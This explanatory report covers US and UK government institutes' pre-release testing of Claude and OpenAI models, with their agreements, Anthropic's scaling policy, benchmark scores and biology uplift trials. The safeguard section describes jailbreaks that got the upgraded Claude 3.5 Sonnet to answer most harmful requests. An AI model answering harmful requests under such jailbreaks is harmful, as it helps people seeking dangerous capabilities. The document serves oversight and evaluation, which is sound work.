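# Unpublished US and UK Government Testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4

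## The government testers, their agreements with Anthropic, and system cards

In late 2024, the AI testing institutes of the US and British governments published two long joint reports on models they had tested before release, one on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the San Francisco company Anthropic, and the other on OpenAI's o1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the Claude 4 models in May 2025. In the system card published with each release, it stated that the same two institutes had tested the new models too. Each card covers the testing in about a paragraph. No joint report on either release has been found, so outsiders know that the tests took place but very little about the results.

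### The two institutes

The US institute was first called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration created it after an October 2023 executive order on AI and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST's August 2024 press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, described the institute's task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines for AI.

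The British government set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and grew out of a taskforce the government had formed earlier that year. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI.

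This explains why the names "U.S. AI Safety Institute" and "U.K. AI Security Institute" both appear in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. Both were correct at the time, because the British government dropped the word "safety" shortly before the card was published, and before the US government did. In documents from this period, "AISI" on its own can mean either body.

On June 3, 2025, less than two weeks after the release of Claude 4, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security, and he gave the center new work, such as assessing the AI systems of adversary countries and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation. Much of the institute's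 work carried over. The department kept the center within NIST and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The US body was therefore still the AI Safety Institute when it tested both Claude releases, although it had worked under a new administration since January.

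The institute took a third name in 2026. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists nearly the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The likely reason is an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The new name was in use by October 12, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials.

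*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the institute is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The institute has no permanent director, and two former officials say its staff now also report informally to the White House. The story also reports that the institute no longer publishes its research, so anyone who wanted the US results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 4 would have to ask the institute for them.

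### The memorandums of understanding

Anthropic gave the institutes its models under memorandums of understanding, documents in which two parties record what they intend to do. NIST announced the US memorandum with Anthropic, and a parallel one with OpenAI, on August 29, 2024. Each sets up a framework for the US institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. NIST also expected joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. The US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memorandums as "non-legally binding".

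NIST's announcement summarizes the memorandum but does not include its text. It leaves out what counts as a major new model, how long before release access begins, whether testers get a version without safeguards, and who decides whether results become public. The only thing NIST said the institute would deliver after a test was feedback to the developer. The long reports of late 2024 went beyond that, so the absence of such reports in 2025 did not break any promise in the announcement.

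Anthropic also had a memorandum of understanding with the UK institute. In the Claude 3.7 system card, Anthropic says both bodies did their testing under "our voluntary Memorandums of Understanding", but does not describe the terms of either memorandum.

Neither institute could require access to a model or block a release, because no statute gave them that power and their agreements with Anthropic were voluntary. If the testers had found something alarming in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they could have told Anthropic or colleagues elsewhere in government and tried to publish their findings, but Anthropic would still have decided whether to release the model.

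The US terms have since changed. On May 5, 2026, NIST's release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

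NIST gave more detail about the testing than it had in 2024. It said that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements allow for work in classified environments. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that remained unreleased. NIST listed information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, so the testers still had no veto.

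The original memorandum of August 2024 almost certainly governed the US testing of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. The revised terms reflect a July 2025 plan and directives to CAISI, which did not have that name until June 2025.

### System cards and the Responsible Scaling Policy

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also uses the older term "model card". Because the developer writes the card, any passage about government testing is the developer's account of somebody else's work, and the developer chooses how much of that work to describe.

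Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), or RSP, commits the company to publishing cards for "significant new models". The policy ties a model's measured capabilities to the safeguards the company must have in place. The version that took effect on October 15, 2024 was in force when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Anthropic can amend the policy with its board's approval.

The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a deployment standard, which concerns misuse, and a security standard, which concerns theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In early 2025, ASL-2 was the default for every Anthropic model. It includes training the model to refuse harmful requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic attackers. The stricter ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse and security that holds against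 a wider range of attackers, including criminal and terrorist groups.

The 2024 policy has two capability thresholds that determine whether a model needs ASL-3. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use one. This help is measured against what the same people could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or speed up AI progress so much that about two years' worth takes one. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks and committed only to continuing assessment.

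Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below the thresholds, or else treat it as having crossed them. To show this, its staff map out the likely threats, run tests, and try to draw out the model's full ability, using versions without the safety training that might hide it. They also forecast how much further tuning could add to that ability. Findings from partner organisations and outside evaluators "should also be incorporated" in the final assessment, "when available". This covers government results, but Anthropic can complete the assessment without them.

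The outcome is a capabilities report, an internal document with the test results, the argument about the thresholds and a recommendation on deployment. According to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote the report for that model and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it. The two teams went through several rounds because the first results showed "complex patterns". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then settled on ASL-2. The report also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

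The scores in that report need not match those in the card, because Anthropic tested more than one version of the model. A snapshot is a copy of a model saved at one point in training, and Anthropic ran its tests on six:

- an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning
- two "helpful-only" snapshots, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests
- two candidates for release
- the model that it finally released

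Some snapshots did better on CBRN tasks and others on cyber or autonomy tasks. Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot in its capabilities report, while the system card mostly shows the final model's scores. Anthropic did not repeat its trials with human participants on the final model, but checked that the model's automated scores were in line with those of the earlier snapshot the participants had used. Differences between snapshots are a greater problem for outside testers, because a result from one snapshot may not hold for the model released to the public.

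The 2024 policy commits Anthropic to "publicly release key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", excluding sensitive details. This includes a summary of the capabilities report whenever Anthropic deploys a model. If Anthropic decides against a public release, it expects in most cases to share the evaluation details with a US government body instead.

The wording on outside input is looser. Anthropic "will solicit" external experts' views while it develops and conducts its assessments, and "may also" seek them before the final decision. The company commits to notifying "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model requires more than ASL-2 protection, but it does not commit to waiting for a reply or to notifying the British government. Anthropic treats its list of specific worrying CBRN capabilities as sensitive, but planned to share it with bodies such as the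 AI safety institutes.

These clauses don't directly address government test results, though such results are arguably "key information" about a model's evaluation. The only summaries the policy mentions are of Anthropic's own reports, and the exception for sensitive details could cover much of what national security testers produce. A card with a single paragraph on the institutes' work is compatible with the policy as written.

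The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists revisions on March 31 and May 14, 2025, so a newer edition applied to Claude 4, which came out eight days after the second revision. What appears to be that edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* repeats the pledge to release key materials and seek input from outside experts. The pledge to notify the US government had not applied to any earlier release, because Claude Opus 4, the larger of the two Claude 4 models, was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3.

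## The joint reports published in late 2024

### The June 2024 test of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The UK institute had already tested an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first half of 2024. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), the company gave the institute that version for a safety evaluation before releasing it on June 20.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (2024) gives slightly more detail. The UK institute tested a "near-final model" and shared its results with the US institute under a memorandum of understanding, made possible by a partnership the two institutes had formed that April. NIST did not announce its own memorandum with Anthropic until August, which probably explains why the US institute received the results and not the model. Anthropic classed the model as ASL-2 after its own tests and did not report the UK institute's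 findings.

It is also unclear how much access the testers had. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 forum post, Zach Stein-Perlman guessed that the UK institute had only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. He noted that Anthropic described its techniques for getting around the model's refusals as "internal". His argument is weak because it relies on what Anthropic didn't say, but it is reasonable to worry that testers who can't get past a model's refusals may miss abilities that users, with much more time, later bring out.

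In May 2024, UK AISI wrote that it would "share more in due course" about its pre-deployment testing. In June, it told the news service MLex that it would publish some of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet results at some point (Hersey, 2024, *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*).

No report under the original model's name seems to have followed. UK AISI's dated list of posts about its work has no entry on that model, and the only entries that name a company's model as tested are the two joint evaluations of late 2024. The list covers only one category of the institute's posts, so a passing mention elsewhere is possible. On October 24, 2024, UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had reported results on four language models and had also "conducted several pre-deployment tests". The four were most likely publicly available models that it had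 assessed that spring.

By the autumn of 2024, the UK institute had tested several unreleased models but had apparently not published a full report on any of them. The two joint reports were exceptions to its usual practice of not publishing full reports, and the lack of a report on either Claude release in 2025 looks like a return to it.

Some scores for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet became public in November 2024, because the institutes used it as a comparison for the upgraded version. Those scores came from the released model, not the near-final one that the UK institute had tested before launch.

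The institutes published a report on one other joint exercise from this period. In October and November 2024, they worked with Singapore's AI safety institute to test Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that was already public. According to NIST, the aim was to learn how to run tests together, and the testers accepted that some of their benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new.

### The upgraded model and the November report

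Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. Its *Model Card Addendum* (2024) mentions the government testing in one sentence, which appears twice, and reports no findings from it. Anthropic decided from its own analysis that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

Four weeks later, on November 19, the two government institutes published their results in a technical report of about fifty pages under the names US AISI and UK AISI. They also published a short summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

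Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period of access before the release, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model came out. The tests covered four domains:

| Domain | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice questions on practical lab research | Findings withheld |
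| Cyberattacks | 40 public hacking challenges | 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | 9 machine learning tasks | 14 groups of software, machine learning and general reasoning tasks |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests combined with known attacks | Harmful requests combined with known and privately developed attacks |

The institutes compared the upgraded model with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The US institute left o1-preview out of its machine learning tasks, and the UK institute reported no scores for it. In those tests, the "best reference model" was therefore the better of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

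The institutes had also tuned their testing software mainly for the two Claude models. This made them less likely to miss a real jump in Claude's abilities, but it may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. They warned that small differences between models could therefore be arbitrary.

#### The agent loop

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, which means that it could use software tools over a series of steps. A language model only produces text, so the testers wrote a program to connect it to a computer. The program repeated the same loop:

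1. It sent the model a prompt with the task, a description of the tools, and a record of every step so far.
2. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action.
3. The program turned the proposal into a command and ran it in an isolated virtual environment. The output went into the next prompt.

The loop ended when the model finished the task or ran out of steps. Depending on the task, the model could use a command line, run Python code, edit files or analyse compiled programs.

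A model can fail such a test because of a flaw in the setup. A tool may time out, for example, or the instructions may leave out something the model needs. To catch these problems, staff first ran early versions of the tests on a separate "development set" of tasks, read the results by hand, and adjusted the prompts and environments. Only then did they run the full set. They used separate tasks for development so that they would not fit the setup to the tasks they were going to score.

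A few faults remained after this process. The UK institute had to repair its Python tool after running the full set of cyber tasks. In some cases the model found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. Staff counted those answers as correct.

The institutes also spent far less running the model than it would cost to have a person do the same tasks. They cautioned that the results might therefore understate what the model could do with more time, more attempts or a better-designed agent.

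### Pass@N and the standard error

For many tasks, the institutes reported Pass@N, the fraction of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt, and Pass@10 counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Pass@10 makes sense when a user can easily check whether an attempt worked and keep trying until one does, such as when someone is trying to break into a system.

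The institutes drew error bars of one standard error on either side of each average. To calculate the standard error, they scored each of the N tasks, took the standard deviation of those scores and divided it by the square root of the number of tasks:

standard error = standard deviation of the task scores ÷ √N

(N here is the number of tasks. In Pass@N it is the number of attempts.)

The US institute's test on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, shows how this works. US AISI and UK AISI published the success rate for each task, so anyone can redo the calculation. The upgraded Sonnet attempted every task ten times. It solved eight tasks every time and never solved 27. It solved the other five in nine, seven, four, four and two of its ten attempts.

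The task scores add up to 8 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 10.6. Dividing by 40 gives a Pass@1 of 26.5%. Pass@10 is higher, at 32.5% (13 out of 40), because each of the 13 tasks that the model solved at least once counts in full.

The standard deviation of the 40 scores is about 0.419, and the square root of 40 is about 6.32. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.066, the figure in the report. The error bar extends one standard error each way, from about 20% to 33%. A 95% confidence interval would extend about two, from 13% to 40%.

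The original Sonnet had a Pass@1 of 25.3% and o1-preview had 25.8%, both well inside the narrower range. The test therefore could not show that the upgraded model was better at these challenges than either.

These error bars mostly reflect the choice of tasks: they show how far the average might have moved if the institute had drawn 40 other challenges of the same sort. Because every model attempted the same 40, the models share some of that uncertainty, and comparing them task by task would distinguish them better than checking whether their bars overlap. The bars don't include error caused by a poorly designed agent.

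### Cyberattack results

On Pass@10, the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of the 40 Cybench challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 35%. Because the challenges come from hacking competitions, the institute could see how long the first human team took to solve each one. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes.

The UK institute chose 47 challenges, and experts rated each by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a software engineer with little or no security knowledge, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. At the non-expert level, Pass@10 was 90% for the upgraded Sonnet, 82% for the original Sonnet and 52% for GPT-4o. At the apprentice level, the figures were 36%, 29% and 0%.

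The upgraded model solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks (36%), and the original solved four (29%). By the institutes' formula, the standard error on the upgraded model's score is about 13 percentage points, so the seven-point difference is weak evidence that the upgraded model is better at these tasks.

Outside the automated tests, UK staff worked through a few tasks alongside the model to see how much help it needed. On one hard challenge, it consistently found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the last one even with extra hints. On another, it made a correct plan once it understood the task but failed to carry it out. These observations suggest that the model's knowledge of attacks exceeded its ability to carry them out.

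The UK institute wrote 32 of its challenges privately, partly to keep the answers out of training data. The models did slightly worse on these than on the public ones. The institute thought the gap could reflect some earlier exposure to the public tasks, but that such exposure did not explain the overall findings.

### Software and AI development results

The institutes tested these skills partly because a model that can improve other AI systems could help build one specialised for causing harm. The US institute used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent must make a machine learning model more accurate or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% means equalling the best known human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best comparison model.

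The institute found no statistically significant improvement over the original Sonnet, despite the upgraded model's apparently clear lead. With only nine tasks, the standard error on the upgraded model's average was about seven points. The report also gives inconsistent figures for the comparison. The original Sonnet averages 46% in the task-by-task results, but the summary of the same test lists 48% for the best comparison model.

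In the UK institute's tests, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded at 66% of software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the original. On general reasoning tasks, such as finding information in documents or on the web, the upgraded model scored 47%, and GPT-4o came second with 35%. There were only two machine learning tasks, which take a human expert between one and six hours. The upgraded model succeeded in 5% of its attempts at them, and the other models never did.

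The UK institute disclosed that, in this part of the work, its staff had not run some tasks the intended number of times and may have recorded some technical faults as model failures. They believed they had fixed most of these errors but could not rule out a remaining bias.

### Biology results and the withheld UK findings

The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. It chose five of the eight categories: DNA and protein sequences, molecular cloning, laboratory protocols, figures, and tables. The developers of LAB-Bench had collected answers from PhD-level experts. The experts could decline to answer a question but the model could not, so the institute gave the experts the score of a random guess for each question they had declined.

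The report charts these results but doesn't print the scores. The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on questions about cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well on tables. On sequence questions, it did slightly better than the experts when it could run Python code with standard biology packages, but significantly worse without those tools. Testing the model only without tools would therefore have missed an ability that an ordinary user could give it by adding them.

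The UK institute's part of this chapter is one sentence: "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time." The institute gave no reason. The sentence implies that findings existed. The institute's published results in the other domains show that it was willing to discuss the model's weaknesses in public, so it evidently treated biology as a special case.

The US findings do not fill this gap. The US institute wrote that it had tested practical research skills but not the model's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with plainly dangerous work. Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons concerns that kind of help. So even the fullest public report on a Claude model left out the government evidence that mattered most to Anthropic's decision about safeguards.

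### Safeguard results

Both institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet with jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The jailbreaks had worked on earlier models, and the institutes adapted them little or not at all for the new one. The US institute got the model to answer most harmful requests in every category it tested. The UK institute judged that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting such answers. Both added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

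These tests covered the model's built-in refusals, but not other protections a developer can use, such as monitoring accounts or blocking users. The institutes also declined to judge which requests a model should refuse, since companies and countries differ on this.

The US institute used another language model to rate the helpfulness of thousands of answers from 1 to 5. Staff checked the model's ratings against their own on 50 answers. The ratings matched exactly on 32 answers and were within one point of each other on 47. The staff had scored without a written standard, so the comparison shows only that the model's ratings roughly matched their intuitions.

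The grader was a helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet. The public could not use this version, so Anthropic had given the US institute more than ordinary access. The institutes did not describe using it in their capability tests.

### The disclaimer

In a disclaimer on the first page of the report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the results do not indicate whether the model is "safe or appropriate for release". They described the findings as preliminary and the assessment as partial, covering a narrow set of domains at one point in time. Judging the actual risk would require information they had not gathered.

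The warning reflected more than legal caution. A month earlier, in its post on the lessons of its first year, UK AISI had argued that the science was too new for outside tests to certify a model as safe. It saw the tests as a way to check companies' claims and inform governments. A joint report on a later model would presumably have carried the same warning, so it could not have settled whether that model was safe.

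The institutes also say in the disclaimer that they tested a pre-deployment version and that an updated version might give different results. Elsewhere in the report, they use the name of the model Anthropic released. It isn't clear whether the tested and released versions were identical.

The institutes planned longer evaluations after release, as far as their voluntary agreements with developers allowed, and wanted to expand their methods "in further exercises", as NIST put it. They did not promise to publish a report each time.

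### The December report on OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024. It disclosed that both institutes had tested a version of the model but left out the findings, as Anthropic had done in October. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes the institutes' evaluations as "not included in this report". The institutes published the findings on December 18 in a second technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

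The second report reuses most of the first report's tests. The main difference is that it has no section on safeguards. The institutes did not explain the omission, but they had tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so an attack on it would have revealed little about the final product.

The early version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and ran the full set of tests again. They still thought a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many tests, and they made no claims about other versions.

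More US government agencies took part this time. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. According to NIST, experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

The main scores from the two reports are below. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models in the same report. In the December report, those models included the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

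| Test | Upgraded Sonnet (Nov.) | Best other (Nov.) | o1 (Dec.) | Best other (Dec.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench, Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: non-expert cyber tasks, Pass@10 | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: apprentice cyber tasks, Pass@10 | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

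The institutes concluded that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models, except in cryptography. On Cybench, it solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. The December report contains an error in o1's score on the apprentice-level cyber tasks. Its opening summary gives 46%, equal to the best comparison model, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.

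In biology, the US institute found o1 generally comparable to the best of the other models. In a new check, it rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. Most of the models did worse on the rewritten questions, which suggests that multiple-choice scores had overstated their ability. The UK institute again withheld its biology findings, in the same words as before.

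In the second report, the institutes' formula for the standard error divides by √(N − 1) instead of √N. The difference is probably only one of notation, because the two formulas give the same answer if the standard deviation is calculated with a divisor of N for the first and N − 1 for the second. For the upgraded Sonnet's Cybench score in November, both give 0.066.

Other changes did affect the results. The upgraded Sonnet's scores differ between the two reports, although the model was already public and the tests had the same names. Its Pass@1 on Cybench rose from 26.5% to 29.8%. Its score on the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% to 46%, partly because the set had shrunk from 14 tasks to 13.

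On MLAgentBench, the upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in November. In December no comparison model scored above 49%, so its average must have fallen by about eight points. That drop was about as large as the upgraded Sonnet's lead over the original in November. Between the two reports, the US institute raised the number of attempts at each task from five to ten, raised the message limit from 60 to 100, and added a cap on the total time for running tools.

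## Claude 3.7 Sonnet: testing reported in one paragraph

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, with a new "extended thinking" mode in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. The main account of the government testing in its 43-page system card is a three-sentence paragraph in section 7.4, "Third Party Assessments". The paragraph covers who tested the model, how Anthropic used the results, and a document that Anthropic gave the testers and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

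### The testers and the domains

Anthropic wrote in the system card that both institutes tested the model before its release, under voluntary memorandums. The US memorandum also provided for access after release, but the card mentions only testing before release.

The tests ran "across the domains outlined in our RSP framework". Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic lists these as CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities (the ability to carry out long technical tasks without help). The sentence could mean that each institute covered all three domains or that they divided the domains between them. It doesn't mention jailbreaks, which both institutes had tried on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

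The card's chapter on CBRN weapons is more specific about the institutes' work. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own because it gave priority to biological risks. It based its views on "chemical risk analysis performed by the UK and US AISIs", but did not say whether that analysis dealt with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in particular or what the institutes concluded. The card includes several pages of biology scores that readers can use to check Anthropic's reasoning, but no chemistry scores.

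Anthropic also relied on a third government tester, which section 7.4 does not mention. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, had been evaluating Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024. Anthropic's March post *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) adds that this work is done in a classified environment. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The card explains that this protects sensitive nuclear information, but gives no such reason for leaving out the institutes' results.

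### How Anthropic used the results

According to the card, the testing "contributed to our understanding of the national security-relevant capabilities" of the model. That would be true whatever the institutes had found. Anthropic repeated the sentence almost word for word in the March post and added no findings.

A letter Anthropic sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on March 6, ten days after the release, came closer to disclosing a result. Anthropic (2025) wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. The company said it had discovered this in its own tests and "validated" it through exercises with the two institutes. If that is accurate, the government testers also saw signs that the model had become more capable in biology.

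The letter is weak evidence, however. The footnote to the claim about the institutes cites only Anthropic's June 2024 announcement of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out eight months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Perhaps Anthropic meant the citation as an example of earlier cooperation. "Validated" could mean that the institutes reproduced the result independently, or only that they agreed with Anthropic's reading of its own data. Anthropic also had a reason to present the exercises as useful, because the same letter urged the administration to preserve the US institute.

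Anthropic's most substantial claim in section 7.4 is that it "drew on this analysis to inform our ASL determination". This implies that at least some results arrived before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer chose ASL-2, but not that the institutes agreed with the decision. The institutes declined in both of their 2024 reports to judge whether a model was fit for release, so they may have taken no position on the safeguards this model needed.

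### What Anthropic gave the testers

In the last sentence of the paragraph, Anthropic states that it gave the institutes and METR a copy of its capabilities report "for feedback". This does not establish that they completed a review. Anthropic did not say whether any of the three replied, whether it changed the report as a result, or whether it sent the report before or after choosing ASL-2.

The institutes received more information than the public, including the capabilities report. Anthropic left some of its CBRN thresholds and results out of the card because it considered them sensitive, but it shared the complete assessment with its "pre-deployment evaluation partners", which presumably included both institutes. Unlike outsiders, government staff could therefore compare their own results with Anthropic's full case for ASL-2. The card does not include any written assessment they may have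 made of that case.

### What the paragraph leaves out

Anthropic did not say when the government testing took place, how long the institutes had, or what access they were given. In its own CBRN tests, Anthropic used extended thinking throughout and a helpful-only version of the model when it could. Testers without either could easily have underestimated the model.

It is also unclear which of the six snapshots the institutes tested. Anthropic focused its own tests on the later ones because they were more likely to resemble the released model. It was more specific about its trials with human participants, writing in the March post that those recruited through the company Sepal AI had used two preview versions, one of them the second helpful-only snapshot.

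The card does not describe any of the institutes' tasks or give any of their scores. By contrast, US AISI (2024) even published the prompt for its automated grader in the joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Readers have no government figure to compare with Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of 34 Cybench hacking challenges. They did have one for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its 2024 tests, the US institute found that this earlier model could solve 13 of the 40 challenges at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic later ran 34 of the challenges and found that the same model solved 14. The two setups differed, but the counts are close enough to give some confidence in Anthropic's figure.

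Anthropic wrote much more about the work of a private contractor, the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte's experts spent three days questioning helpful-only and standard versions of Claude about biological weapons, to judge whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Anthropic reported that the experts found Claude sometimes more capable than its predecessor, but still prone to errors that would have prevented success in the real world. The results suggested that ASL-3 protections were unnecessary. Anthropic's account is three short paragraphs long and contains nothing that would help an attacker. Readers would have learned from a similar summary of the institutes' work how much access the institutes had and whether they too thought ASL-2 was enough.

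### A close decision about safeguards

The institutes' opinion would have been especially useful for this model because Anthropic's own evidence was mixed. The company concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds, but in the same part of the card it wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Three months later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

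In the main biology trials, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic ran the trial with people recruited through Sepal and with its own employees:

| Participants | Average score without Claude | Average score with Claude | Ratio |
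|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1 |
| Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 80% in the group with Claude would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that a score below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. Both groups scored between 50% and 80%.

The company also used the ratio of the two averages, which it calls "uplift". Its threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. The measured uplift of 2.1 is below both limits, but the margins on the scores are wide. If they represent uncertainty in the averages, the Sepal group's true average with Claude could be as high as 71%. Dividing that by 24% gives an uplift of about 3.0, above the lower limit.

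Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a long series of virology tasks. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 capabilities and one above 80% as indicating them, and by its own account this result did neither. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, the model beat the experts on 17, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

Anthropic's case for ASL-2 therefore depended on how it weighed the results together. Its main argument was that no participant had produced a convincing plan without critical failures, even though one employee scored 91%. This is a good reason to doubt that the model could take a novice all the way to a weapon. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in a written exercise translates to the real world, and experts in biological weapons could reasonably have disagreed about this. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later told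 a House of Representatives committee, in written answers to its questions about government testing, that the company's national security expertise is "limited relative to the federal government" (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February, days before the release, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Dario Amodei, the chief executive, they feared that people could use the model to help create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, summarising a *TIME* investigation, reports that Anthropic delayed the release by ten days while staff studied the results of a controlled trial. Because Anthropic gave no dates for the government tests, outsiders can't tell whether the institutes finished before this episode or helped to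 resolve it.

### What METR published

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet within weeks of its release. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated the model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can be before the model becomes unlikely to complete it. The paper measured a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

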